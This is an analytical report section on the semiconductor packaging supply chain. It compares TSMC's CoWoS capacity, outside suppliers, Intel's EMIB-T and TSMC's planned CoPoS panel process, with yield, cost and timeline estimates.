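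Malta's effect on CoWoS supply depends heavily on whether it makes full-size interposers or the small silicon bridges used in CoWoS-L. A 300-millimetre wafer holds 17 interposers of 3.3 reticles but about 1,300 bridges of 50 square millimetres. At ten bridges per package, one wafer of bridges is enough for 130 packages, or about 16 CoWoS wafers of Rubin accelerators. GlobalFoundries mentioned interposers and embedded deep-trench capacitors, but not bridges. If it makes only full-size silicon interposers, they will go into packages of up to 3.3 reticles and directly add little to the supply of the largest accelerators.

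DIGITIMES's *TSMC updates* (2026) described the deal as closing a gap in American packaging, but other gaps remain. Interposers from Malta will have to go to Asia for assembly, as dies from Phoenix do, until a suitable chip-on-wafer line opens in the United States.

Vanguard already makes silicon interposers for TSMC under contract. TSMC has not had a seat on Vanguard's board since June 2024. It reduced its stake in May 2026 and said it had no plans to sell more shares in the foreseeable future. TSMC's statement did not include interposer volumes, so Vanguard's share of the supply could be small or large.

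There is less evidence about UMC, another Taiwanese foundry. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a report by the Taiwanese site TechNews, lists UMC and Amkor among the companies getting overflow business from CoWoS but does not specify what UMC supplies. UMC most likely supplies interposers, because it makes wafers and is not mainly a packaging company, but they could be for an OSAT's packages instead of TSMC's.

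TSMC's reported conversion of some older chip lines to make interposers and bridges suggests that it was short of these parts or expected to be, so the extra supply should help. But parts from more suppliers will be less uniform, and TSMC may have to adjust its assembly process for wafers from Malta.

### How much capacity outsiders add

Morgan Stanley's September estimates give a rough idea of how much CoWoS work other companies do. The table subtracts what TSMC can process, if its capacity rises steadily to the bank's year-end figures, from the bank's worldwide totals:

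| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers worldwide | 1,390,000 | 2,510,000 |
| TSMC | 1,200,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Other companies | 190,000 | 530,000 |
| Other companies' share | 14% | 21% |

On these figures, outside suppliers would provide about 30 percent of the growth in 2027. Their share of accelerators is probably smaller, since DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package about 86 percent of high-end cloud accelerators that year. OSATs may package many of the server processors and network chips, which would explain the difference by leaving more of TSMC's lines for accelerators.

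CNA reported in July that ASE, SPIL, the packaging company Powertech and the testing company KYEC were benefiting from work that TSMC lacked the capacity to do. Amkor has a ten-year advanced-packaging agreement with TSMC and a multi-year one with Nvidia, according to StatementDog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Outside suppliers relieve TSMC's shortage of buildings and staff more than its shortage of tools, because ASE's full-process lines need many of the same machines from many of the same toolmakers. Sending a plating machine to ASE instead of TSMC adds to the industry's capacity only if ASE can start using it sooner.

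Outsourcing packaging does not increase the supply of processor dies or memory. A Rubin accelerator packaged by ASE needs the same dies, memory and substrate as one packaged by TSMC. In October 2025, ASE said the glass cloth used in substrates could run short, though it had not yet felt any real effect.

Most of the added capacity will also be in Taiwan. Wu said in July that ASE would first build fully automated lines there and move them abroad, possibly to the United States, once they were efficient enough. The group's sites in California do test development and support chip design. For now, a customer that moves work from TSMC to ASE gets a second supplier but faces the same risk from an earthquake or blockade.

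### Who pays for a failed package

It is harder to tell who has to find the fault in a bad package when several companies worked on it than when one company did everything from interposer to final test. Suppose a package fails its final test because of a crack near one corner. The interposer may have been weak, TSMC may have damaged it while attaching the dies, the substrate may have been too warped, or the OSAT may have heated the joints unevenly. Each company can have test results showing that its own part was good when it left the factory.

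Testing at every handover narrows the possibilities, but it takes up scarce testers. It also misses damage that appears only after the next round of heating.

The parts an OSAT could ruin are worth far more than its fee. TSMC and ASE do not publish how they share losses, but suppose an OSAT charges $100 to mount a module and keeps $27 of it as gross profit, in line with ASE's margin. The module contains $3,800 of dies and memory, like a B200. If the OSAT had to pay for every module it ruined, a failure rate of 0.7 percent would wipe out its gross profit. At 2 percent, it would lose an average of $49 per module.

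An OSAT would therefore want a contract that limits its liability, perhaps to its own fee, or a higher price for taking the risk. If its liability is limited, most of the loss falls on whoever owns the dies and memory, usually the accelerator company or TSMC. The OSAT still has a strong reason to be careful, because customers can take their next product elsewhere.

Interposer suppliers pose much less of a problem because TSMC can reject a faulty interposer before attaching any dies. At $2,000 a wafer and 17 interposers per wafer, the loss on each one is about $120.

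## Intel's EMIB-T as an alternative to CoWoS

Intel sells an alternative to CoWoS called EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), which needs neither TSMC's packaging lines nor an interposer. Outside companies that take on CoWoS work, by contrast, still follow TSMC's process. At a press briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel announced initial production of EMIB-T, its version for large AI accelerators, for one unnamed customer. Intel plans to increase output in 2027, as 권 (2026) reported in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*.

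### Bridges inside the substrate

EMIB embeds its silicon bridges in the substrate, whereas CoWoS-L holds them in an interposer on top of it. The manufacturer places each bridge, which is a few millimetres across, in a shallow cavity and builds the top layers of wiring over it. The bridge lies under the facing edges of two neighbouring dies and carries the traffic between them. Power and slower signals use the substrate's ordinary wiring.

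The package Intel presented in December has a central compute die surrounded by HBM stacks and input/output dies, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Every die sits directly on the substrate, so the factory avoids the second round of soldering that CoWoS needs. The factory can also discard a faulty substrate before attaching any dies, as TSMC can with a faulty interposer.

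The original EMIB has a weakness in power delivery. The circuits that communicate with HBM are at the edge of the processor, directly above the bridge, which is a solid piece of silicon. Their current has to rise beside the bridge and then travel sideways, and the longer path lowers the voltage. For example, if 20 amperes pass through an extra milliohm of wiring, the voltage falls by 20 millivolts, nearly 3 percent of a 0.75-volt supply. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridge, so the current can go straight up.

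Faster memory makes a steady supply more important. At the 2026 ECTC packaging conference, Intel presented EMIB-T with HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, running at at least 12 gigabits per second per connection (Mujtaba, 2026, *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits*). With 2,048 connections, that is about 3.1 terabytes per second per stack.

### EMIB-T and CoWoS-L compared

| | CoWoS-L | EMIB-T |
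|---|---|---|
| Largest size in production | 5.5 reticles of interposer | 9 reticles of dies and memory, according to Intel |
| Goal for 2028 | 14 reticles of interposer | 12 reticles or more |
| Wiring between dies | Fine in the bridges, coarser across the interposer | Fine in the bridges, ordinary substrate wiring elsewhere |
| Yield | Over 98%, according to TSMC | About 90%, according to press reports |
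| Production | In volume since 2024 | First batches in late 2026 |

The sizes are not directly comparable because, as GeekRadar explains, TSMC counts the area of the interposer, including the gaps between dies, while Intel's figure for this package counts only the compute and memory silicon. If an HBM stack covers 120 square millimetres, the B200 has about 3.1 reticles of silicon on an interposer of roughly 3.5, and Rubin has 3.2 on a reported 5.5. At those ratios, Intel's nine reticles of silicon would need an interposer of 10 to 15 reticles. Intel's package is therefore probably much larger than anything TSMC makes in volume, and may be close to the size TSMC plans for 2028.

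That would also reconcile two seemingly conflicting claims. In April, Wei said TSMC was supplying the largest packages by reticle size. In December, Seok-Hee Lee, who runs Intel's packaging business, said no other company had started producing nine-reticle packages. Both can be true because Intel's production started later, though Intel has made only first batches so far.

Intel's nine-reticle package measures about 120 by 120 millimetres, compared with 80 by 80 for the previous class. A common substrate panel size, 510 by 515 millimetres, holds 36 of the smaller packages but only 16 of the larger ones, the latter matching Morgan Stanley's estimate. Intel eventually wants to make packages 240 millimetres on a side, and only four of those would fit.

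The number of bridges rises even faster than the area, from 12 in the 80-millimetre package to about 20 at 120 millimetres and more than 200 at 240. If the manufacturer embeds each bridge correctly 99.9 percent of the time, 98 percent of substrates with 20 bridges will be good, but only 82 percent of those with 200. Intel is working with customers on ways to repair faults, according to another journalist's report on the same briefing, *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화* (권, 2026).

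EMIB-T and CoWoS-L both connect neighbouring dies with silicon bridges, so neither has an obvious advantage in wiring density there. CoWoS-L has an advantage for dies farther apart, because its interposer has a layer of wiring finer than a substrate's.

EMIB's effect on warpage is mixed. An interposer acts as one wide, stiff sheet, so its expansion mismatch with the substrate builds up across its whole width, whereas EMIB attaches each die separately and limits the buildup to one die. With the expansion figures used earlier for CoWoS, the mismatch reaches about 98 micrometres at the corner of an 80-by-57-millimetre interposer but only 42 at the corner of a full-size die. However, EMIB tolerates much less movement, because the joints above a bridge may be only 45 micrometres apart, compared with about 130 for the joints between an interposer and the substrate. The substrate is also larger,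 and GeekRadar names keeping it flat as one of the main tests of the new production line.

The reported yield of EMIB-T has not changed much. In August, *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) gave the same 90 percent figure that the press had reported in May. Lee said at a December briefing that substrate yield was above Intel's year-end target, but reports of the briefing do not give the target. Substrate yield also excludes the most expensive failures, which happen after the dies are in place.

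EMIB should save money by doing without an interposer, but there is no independent price comparison. At B200 prices, a yield of 90 percent instead of 98 costs an extra $344 per good package. Packaging averages 15 percent of production cost across the chips that Epoch AI tracks. At that share, packaging would account for roughly $1,000 of the B200's $6,400 production cost, and EMIB-T would have to be about a third cheaper than CoWoS to make up for the extra scrap. For a nine-reticle package, with about three times as much silicon, the extra scrap would cost around $1,000.

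A customer who cannot get CoWoS capacity may accept EMIB-T's lower yield. If it has 100,000 sets of dies and memory and nowhere else to package them, it gets 90,000 accelerators by using EMIB-T and none by waiting. But if dies are scarce and CoWoS slots are available, moving the same 100,000 sets to Intel reduces output from 98,000 to 90,000.

Intel has a long record with related processes. *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* (Shilov, 2026) dates Intel's first use of advanced packaging to 2017–2019, at least five years after TSMC began volume production of CoWoS. Intel says it has shipped more than 150 million units that use Foveros, its process for stacking dies, or EMIB-M, a version of EMIB with built-in capacitors. This is good evidence that Intel can place bridges and stack dies in volume, but weaker evidence that it can mass-produce 120-millimetre packages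 full of HBM, which are much harder to make.

*Hot Chips 2026* (Schilling, 2026) reported in August that Intel was turning away from EMIB for its own processors but had great hopes for it with outside customers. This shift could free capacity for those customers, but it would also make the packaging lines more dependent on their orders.

### Customers and capacity

| Customer | Date | What the business covers | Evidence |
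|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18 November 2026 | EMIB for Azure's own chips | Agreement announced by both companies |
| Amazon Web Services and Cisco | 4 December 2026 | Intel advanced packaging | Named by Intel |
| Unnamed company | 4 December 2026 | EMIB-T, with a finished design and first batches in production | Intel's statement |
| Google | July 2026 | EMIB-T for a future TPU | Press report |

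Microsoft is the best-documented customer. Shilov (2026) reports that it was the first company to commit publicly to EMIB. Intel (2026) also announced a wider agreement on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, that combines packaging with Intel's Xeon server processors.

The announcement did not include a contract value or volume, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026), and did not specify which chip Intel would package. Microsoft's first two AI accelerators, Maia 100 and Maia 200, use CoWoS-S. The compute dies of Maia 300, released in October, are made on a process in TSMC's 2-nanometre family. If Intel packages a later Maia chip with TSMC dies, TSMC will lose the packaging work but keep the wafer order.

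The Google report is weaker evidence. In July, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) said that Google had reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for a TPU code-named Humufish. Intel's unnamed first customer could be Google, Microsoft, Amazon or a company that nobody has mentioned.

Intel also reports more than 20 test projects with customers in 2026. Customers use test chips to measure the process before committing to it, so these projects indicate customer interest but are not orders.

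According to the December briefing, Intel plans to invest about $2.7 billion in 2027 and 2028 in equipment and automation at its packaging complex in Penang, Malaysia. The advanced-packaging plant there is 99 percent built. A new assembly and test plant, PG18, started initial operations in 2026 and will officially open in January 2027. 권 adds that Amkor's EMIB work for Intel in South Korea is on schedule.

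None of this gives a capacity in packages per month. As a rough guide, TSMC's 2026 budget implied that each additional 1,000 CoWoS wafers a month would cost $100 million to $213 million. At that price, $2.7 billion would buy the equivalent of 13,000 to 27,000 wafers a month, or 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's forecast capacity at the end of 2028. The true figure could be well outside this range, because EMIB uses different equipment and some of the Penang money may go to ordinary assembly. Even so, Intel looks more like a useful second source than a replacement for TSMC.

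### Why TSMC welcomed a competitor

Wei's tone changed between April and July. In April he stressed the size of TSMC's own packages and told Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley that "we don't leave any business on the table". In July he said that packaging was limiting customers' growth and that he hoped EMIB-T would succeed and take on some of TSMC's load. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) linked his answer to market speculation that Intel and Samsung would pick up orders TSMC could not fill.

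One reading is that TSMC really does benefit. The other is that Wei was making the best of losing business. The money at stake on a B200-sized accelerator suggests that the answer depends on whether TSMC has room:

| | TSMC's packaging lines are full | TSMC has a free slot |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue if Intel packages the chip | $900 for the dies | $900 for the dies |
| TSMC's revenue if Intel does not | Nothing | $900 for the dies and about $1,000 for packaging |
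| Effect of Intel's offer | Gains $900 | Loses about $1,000 |

The gain also requires spare dies, which only some customers had in July. The gain should grow as the new 3-nanometre fabs open, if packaging is still in short supply by then.

Wei's welcome was probably sincere, but it gives TSMC no reason to leave the business to Intel once TSMC's own lines have spare capacity. In April he told Sunny Lin of UBS that TSMC based its capacity plans on customer demand, not on competitors. In July he told Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan that TSMC considered the competition whenever it thought about business.

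TSMC's conduct will be better evidence than either statement. If it sees Intel mainly as relief from the shortage, it should keep supplying tested dies to Intel's customers on normal terms after the shortage ends. It might instead offer discounts or better wafer allocations to companies that also buy its packaging if it sees Intel mainly as a threat. When Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked whether TSMC would help customers who had problems with a new packaging process, Wei said it would do whatever it could for their business, which points to cooperation.

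### Whether packaging leads to wafer orders

Losing some packaging business would do TSMC limited harm, since packaging brings in only slightly more than a tenth of its revenue. Some investors worry more that companies that come to Intel for packaging may later have Intel make their chips too. Haas Liu of Bank of America raised a related concern in July, asking whether EMIB-T could reduce the value of TSMC's whole business. The investment-research firm Morningstar has called the worry overblown.

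Wei replied to Liu that front-end and back-end work were "two different things". If they were the same, he said, ASE would also have become a competitor in wafers. The example is weaker than it sounds because ASE has no leading-edge fabs, so its packaging customers could not order processor wafers from it. Intel does have such fabs, and its newest process in production, 18A, had reached a yield of 70 percent by November, according to Shilov.

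Packaging has also helped TSMC sell wafers, so the two businesses are not completely separate. But TSMC's customers usually came for the wafers first. Intel has to persuade packaging customers to buy its wafers as well, and they may be satisfied with Intel's packaging but still prefer TSMC's transistors.

Intel is trying to sell packaging both with its wafers and on its own. Chen (2026), in *Intel reassigns global fabs, eyes early 14A and EMIB-T AI wins*, cited supply-chain sources who said Intel wanted a single manufacturing platform running from wafers to final test, including 14A, the process that follows 18A. In June, Intel also made packaging a standalone business under Seok-Hee Lee, a former head of SK Hynix, according to James (2026) in *Intel hires former SK hynix chief Seok-Hee Lee*. That should make it easier to sell packaging to companies that don't want Intel's wafers.

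If wafer orders do follow, they will probably start with small dies. If the 70 percent yield refers to a 120-square-millimetre die and defects occur at random, only about 9 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would be free of defects, though designers can include spare circuits to save many of the others. With a multi-die package, a customer can try Intel cautiously by ordering an input/output die from it and keeping the compute dies at TSMC.

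The two kinds of switch also take very different amounts of time. Moving a design from CoWoS to EMIB-T means rearranging the contacts on the dies to match the bridges, then redesigning the power supply, substrate and cooling. If the redesign takes six months, new wafers four, assembly two and reliability testing six, the total is 18 months, or less if some steps overlap. Intel's validation of HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron may save some work, but each finished product still needs its own tests. Most customers would find it easier to wait for their next chip to switch than to redesign one already in production.

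Wei says changing wafer suppliers takes about five years, from learning the technology and running test chips to preparing capacity and reaching volume production. On that estimate, a company that chose Intel at the end of 2026 would not have chips in volume until late 2031. Wei has a reason to make leaving TSMC sound slow, and companies that have already run test chips at Intel could move sooner. But TSMC is unlikely to lose many wafer orders before the end of the decade because of a packaging contract signed in 2026.

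The Microsoft agreement offers an early test. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure* describes it as covering EMIB packaging and several years of Xeon supply, and doesn't mention Intel making Azure's own dies. If the next few Maia chips combine Intel packaging with TSMC compute dies, that will support Wei's view. An order for compute dies on 18A or 14A would support the investors' fear, but less strongly during a wafer shortage, when Microsoft might order from Intel only because TSMC was full. A stronger test is whether Intel's packaging customers go on to order its wafers more often than similar companies that package everything at TSMC.

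## Square panels in place of round wafers: CoPoS

Intel makes its EMIB-T packages on rectangular panels, while TSMC still builds CoWoS interposers on round wafers. TSMC plans to replace the wafer with a square panel in CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate). The panel measures 310 by 310 millimetres, according to a Commercial Times report cited by TrendForce. That gives it an area of 96,100 square millimetres, about 1.36 times that of a 300-millimetre wafer.

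CoWoS-S has to use a round wafer because its interposer is a slice of silicon, and silicon crystals grow as cylinders. In CoWoS-L, the wafer is only a temporary support for the interposer, and it is round because wafer-fab tools accept only that shape. A CoPoS line would probably follow much the same steps as CoWoS-L, but with a square support.

### How many interposers fit

Square interposers cannot fill the curved rim of a wafer, and larger ones usually leave more of it empty. The table uses the same method as the earlier wafer counts and leaves out the gaps needed for sawing. A 3-millimetre unusable border would not change the panel counts.

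| Interposer size | Side of a square | Per wafer | Per panel | Gain | Wafer area used | Panel area used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | 67.6 mm | 10 | 16 | 1.6 times | 65% | 76% |
| 9.5 reticles | 88.8 mm | 5 | 9 | 1.8 times | 56% | 74% |
| 12 reticles | 100 mm | 4 | 9 | 2.25 times | 57% | 94% |
| 14 reticles | 107.8 mm | 3 | 4 | 1.33 times | 49% | 48% |

The gain depends on how well the interposers fit the panel. Three 100-millimetre squares fit almost exactly along a 310-millimetre side. A square 14-reticle interposer measures 107.8 millimetres on a side, and three in a row would be 13 millimetres too long, so the panel holds only two rows of two and more than half of its area is wasted. The panel still holds a third more of these interposers than a wafer does, but it also has about a third more area, so the square shape yields no gain per unit of area.

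Designers can avoid this by changing the interposer's proportions. An interposer of 100 by 116 millimetres also covers 14 reticles, and a panel holds six such interposers, compared with three on a wafer.

The Commercial Times reported that panels would raise the number of units per carrier from 4 to between 9 and 12. The low end matches the 12-reticle row. Twelve would fit if each interposer measured about 76 by 101 millimetres, or 9.2 reticles. A wafer would hold four or five interposers of that size. The reported range is therefore plausible, but only for interposers whose size and shape suit the panel.

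In a June post reproduced by ProPakistani (2026), the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that CoPoS should improve the economics of packages above the 9.5-reticle class. TSMC does not need panels to reach those sizes, because it plans to make its 14-reticle packages on wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026) reports that TSMC's Kevin Zhang broadly accepted that CoPoS would complement CoWoS. The article also compares the 310-millimetre panel with today's packages of 120 by 150 millimetres, but TSMC would cut several modules from each panel.

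Panels have a much bigger advantage for interposers well beyond 14 reticles in size. Above about 21 reticles, a wafer holds only one square interposer, while a panel holds four if each is no larger than about 28 reticles.

### The yield a panel process needs

Panels save money only if the lower cost of each interposer outweighs the cost of any extra scrap. In a hypothetical case, packaging one CoWoS wafer costs $14,000, based on roughly $1,000 per package and 14 packages per wafer. A panel costs 1.36 times as much, in proportion to its area, and a 12-reticle package contains $10,000 of dies and memory. Packaging then costs $3,500 per unit on a wafer and about $2,100 on a panel. If the wafer process has a 98 percent yield, the panel process breaks even at 88 percent.

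For square 14-reticle packages containing $12,000 of silicon, the panel process would need a yield of about 98.5 percent, slightly higher than the wafer process's yield. With the oblong shape, 89 percent would be enough.

Other companies already package chips on panels, using a simpler process called fan-out panel-level packaging. TrendForce cites supply-chain sources who said customers' pilot programmes had reached yields of 90 percent. But Innolux and Powertech use that process for small parts such as power-management chips. A package with several processors and a dozen or more memory stacks has far more connections that can fail, so the break-even yield of 88 percent may be hard to reach at first. Customers may also insist on a higher yield while dies and memory are scarce.

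### Keeping a panel flat

The corners of a 310-millimetre square panel are 219 millimetres from its centre, while the edge of a wafer is 150 millimetres from its centre. If both bend with the same curvature, height above the centre grows with the square of the distance from it, so the panel's corners lift about 2.1 times as far as the wafer's edge. A panel that bends too much can slip from a robot's grip, fail to lie flat on a vacuum chuck or go out of focus in a lithography tool. Supply-chain sources cited by TrendForce in April called warpage one of the biggest obstacles to mass production.

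Manufacturers can reduce warpage by using smaller panels. Samsung is moving from panels of 600 by 600 millimetres to 415 by 510, a change that Korean press reports attribute to warpage, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Runs Dual-Track Evaluation on CoPoS Pilot Line* (2026). At the same curvature, the corners of Samsung's new panel would lift about 40 percent less than those of the old one, and the corners of TSMC's smaller panel would lift 73 percent less. ASE instead built wiring on a 600-millimetre panel and then cut the panel into four for assembly on existing equipment, as Ahmad and colleagues report.

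But a small panel wastes a larger share of its area. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres would hold 16 square interposers of 14 reticles, four times as many as TSMC's panel, with only 2.7 times the area.

### Coating and fine wiring

To pattern a wafer, a factory drops photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the centre and spins the wafer until the liquid forms an even film. An even film is harder to achieve on a square panel because the liquid reaches the sides before the corners. In 2024, a chip executive told Nikkei Asia that coating the new shape was one of the bottlenecks and that toolmakers would redesign their equipment only if pushed by a company as rich as TSMC, according to TweakTown's *TSMC exploring 'radically new' semiconductor packaging technique called panel-level packaging*.

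Pressing a ready-made dry film onto the panel avoids the need for spinning. The Japanese materials company Resonac used dry film to develop a process for making an interposer with embedded bridges on a 320-millimetre panel, with lines and gaps of 2 micrometres, as fine as those in CoWoS-R. In separate work, Resonac built a four-layer structure with 2-micrometre wiring on a glass panel of the same size. Ahmad and colleagues describe both results, which show that such fine wiring is possible on a panel slightly larger than TSMC's but do not include the yield of a complete package. ASE's wiring on the 600-millimetre panel was coarser, with 5-micrometre lines and 8-micrometre gaps.

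Lithography may benefit from the change. Ushio, a Japanese maker of lithography equipment, resolved lines and gaps of 1.5 micrometres across an area of 18 reticles in one exposure. Such a tool could pattern a 14-reticle interposer without stitching. If CoPoS uses silicon bridges as CoWoS-L does, the bridges can provide the finest connections, so the panel will not need wiring below 1 micrometre.

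Even so, Zhang said in June that across the industry the "wafer-level-based process is far more advanced than panel", and that panels could not yet handle patterns as complex as those on wafers. His assessment is credible because TSMC is developing both processes and has little reason to understate what panels can do.

### Tools without a common size

Toolmakers can sell the same 300-millimetre wafer machine to every large chipmaker, but panels have no standard size. TSMC uses 310 by 310 millimetres, Powertech uses 515 by 510, and Samsung is moving to 415 by 510. A toolmaker that designs a machine for one of these sizes may find few other buyers, which raises the price and slows development.

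ASE's choice could help make TSMC's panel size a standard. Tien Wu said the group aimed to finish a fully automated line for 310-millimetre panels by the end of 2026 and then start pilot production, DIGITIMES reported in February. If TSMC and ASE both order tools for the same panel, suppliers can spread their development costs. The common size might also let TSMC send panel work to ASE, as it now does with some steps of CoWoS.

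TSMC is also making suppliers compete. The Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, reported that TSMC was comparing two sets of equipment at its pilot line in Longtan, in northern Taiwan, one led by large international toolmakers and the other supplied by Taiwanese companies. Candidates to supply deposition, cleaning and wiring tools include Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and SCREEN in the international group and Scientech and GPTC in the Taiwanese group. The international companies have more experience with mass production, while the Taiwanese ones offer lower prices and faster support. Having two sets of suppliers would also make TSMC less exposed to the equipment shortages that have slowed its CoWoS expansion.

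### Glass as a carrier, a core or an interposer

Press reports often treat CoPoS as a glass technology, but glass could have three separate uses in it:

- **Temporary carrier.** The factory builds the wiring on a sheet of glass and later removes the sheet. Glass is flat and stiff, and makers can adjust its composition so that it expands at a chosen rate.
- **Substrate core.** A sheet of glass replaces the resin and glass cloth in the middle of the substrate, below the interposer layer. It stays in the finished package.
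- **Interposer.** Glass replaces the silicon or polymer layer directly beneath the dies.

Kuo expects CoPoS to use the first two, 许 reports in the Wallstreetcn article *郭明錤：预计台积电CoPoS 2028下半年量产，英伟达最新AI芯片或率先用上*. Kuo says the carrier measures 310 by 310 millimetres, while suppliers cut the substrate cores from larger sheets of 510 by 515 millimetres. Layers of the insulating film ABF cover both sides of the core. He calls the idea of a glass interposer a misunderstanding.

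DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) does forecast glass interposers, but only in an advanced version of CoPoS. The two accounts are compatible if TSMC starts with a removable glass carrier and adopts glass interposers later. The Commercial Times likewise described replacing silicon interposers with glass as a longer-term goal.

A glass core or interposer needs tens of thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-glass vias, because glass does not conduct electricity. Glass is also brittle, so making the holes can leave tiny cracks that grow as the package heats and cools. DIGITIMES reports that Ibiden, a leading Japanese substrate maker, expects the industry to overcome these problems only by 2030. That timeline would also threaten Kuo's date, since his version has a glass core with the same kind of holes. TSMC could avoid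 the delay by introducing panels first with ordinary substrates, because a square carrier does not require a glass core.

TSMC has tested a glass core with Ibiden and Innolux on an 85-by-110-millimetre CoWoS package with a 5-reticle module. Compared with an ordinary substrate, the glass version reduced warpage by 16 percent, thermal expansion by 19 percent and the electrical resistance of the power supply by 27 percent, according to 龙 in *从CoWoS到CoPoS，台积电玻璃基板验证突破封装性能瓶颈*. In the earlier warpage example, a 19 percent reduction in the substrate's expansion would cut the mismatch from 80 micrometres to about 61.

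The article also says the test produced no "severe warpage", which seems to be a misreading of the industry term SeWaRe. Ahmad and colleagues define SeWaRe as a sideways crack that starts at the cut edge of a glass sheet, so TSMC's result means that the edges did not crack. The packaging company STATS ChipPAC found that its glass-core packages failed every stage of testing without a protective edge coating and passed with one. Intel reported no such cracks after thermal-shock tests on pieces cut from a 510 by 515 millimetre glass panel. Ahmad and colleagues still consider glass cores unready for high-volume use.

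### The pilot line and its timetable

TSMC's development teams began receiving CoPoS tools in February 2026, according to the Commercial Times. In early June, Wei told shareholders that the pilot line was in place as planned and that he expected mass production in two to three years, TrendForce reported. Later that month, *Global suppliers race accelerates* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said the first demonstration tools were at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary. The reports of lines at VisEra and in Longtan may refer to the same project.

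In July, Laura Chen asked Wei about glass carriers, cores and substrates. He said TSMC was developing an alternative to CoWoS to lower costs and that it would take "about another one year to be mature" before production. In TSMC's transcript, he refers to a "pipeline" he had announced earlier, probably a mishearing of "pilot line". He did not name CoPoS, but its pilot line was the only one he had discussed in April.

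| Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First tools delivered | TrendForce |
| June 2026 | Pilot line in place; demonstration tools at VisEra | TrendForce, Chen |
| 2027 | Small-volume trial production | TrendForce |
| About July 2027 | Process mature | TSMC |
| Second half of 2028 | Volume production, according to Kuo | 许 |
| End of 2028 | Volume production in Chiayi | TrendForce |
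| 2029 or 2030 | First products | Tom's Hardware |
| 2030 or later | Version with glass interposers | DIGITIMES |

Wei's two statements are consistent. If TSMC orders production tools once the process is mature in July 2027, and delivery, installation and approval take 13 to 20 months as they do for CoWoS, volume production would start between August 2028 and March 2029. New kinds of tools could take longer to approve. Taiwan's industry doubted a Korean report of mass production in 2027, according to TechNews' *韓媒曝台積電 PLP 最快 2027 年量產，台灣業界質疑時程太早，仍以 CoPoS 為首要重點* (2026). That date fits trial production better.

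Little news of the line has emerged since July, so it is unclear whether the tools have passed their tests or what yield the line has reached. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Chen (2026), in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, reported at the end of June that the whole supply chain was under a gag order.

### Too late for the present shortage

Panels will add almost nothing to the supply of accelerators before the second half of 2028. In February, DIGITIMES reported that TSMC had decided to prioritize CoWoS expansion for the next two years. By August, Jun He was saying that CoWoS capacity was "getting very close" to demand, according to TrendForce. If he is right, CoPoS may arrive after the worst of the packaging shortage, and its main benefit would be cheaper large packages.

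CoPoS would also add only modest capacity at first. If TSMC opened a line for 10,000 panels a month at the end of 2028 and used it for square 12-reticle interposers, the line could make 90,000 packages a month. Making that many with CoWoS would take 22,500 wafers, about 9 percent of the 260,000 wafers a month that Morgan Stanley forecasts for that date. With square 14-reticle interposers, the same line would replace only about 13,300 wafers a month. Kuo names Feynman, a future Nvidia accelerator, as a likely first user, so the dimensions of Feynman's package could largely determine how much capacity the first panels add.
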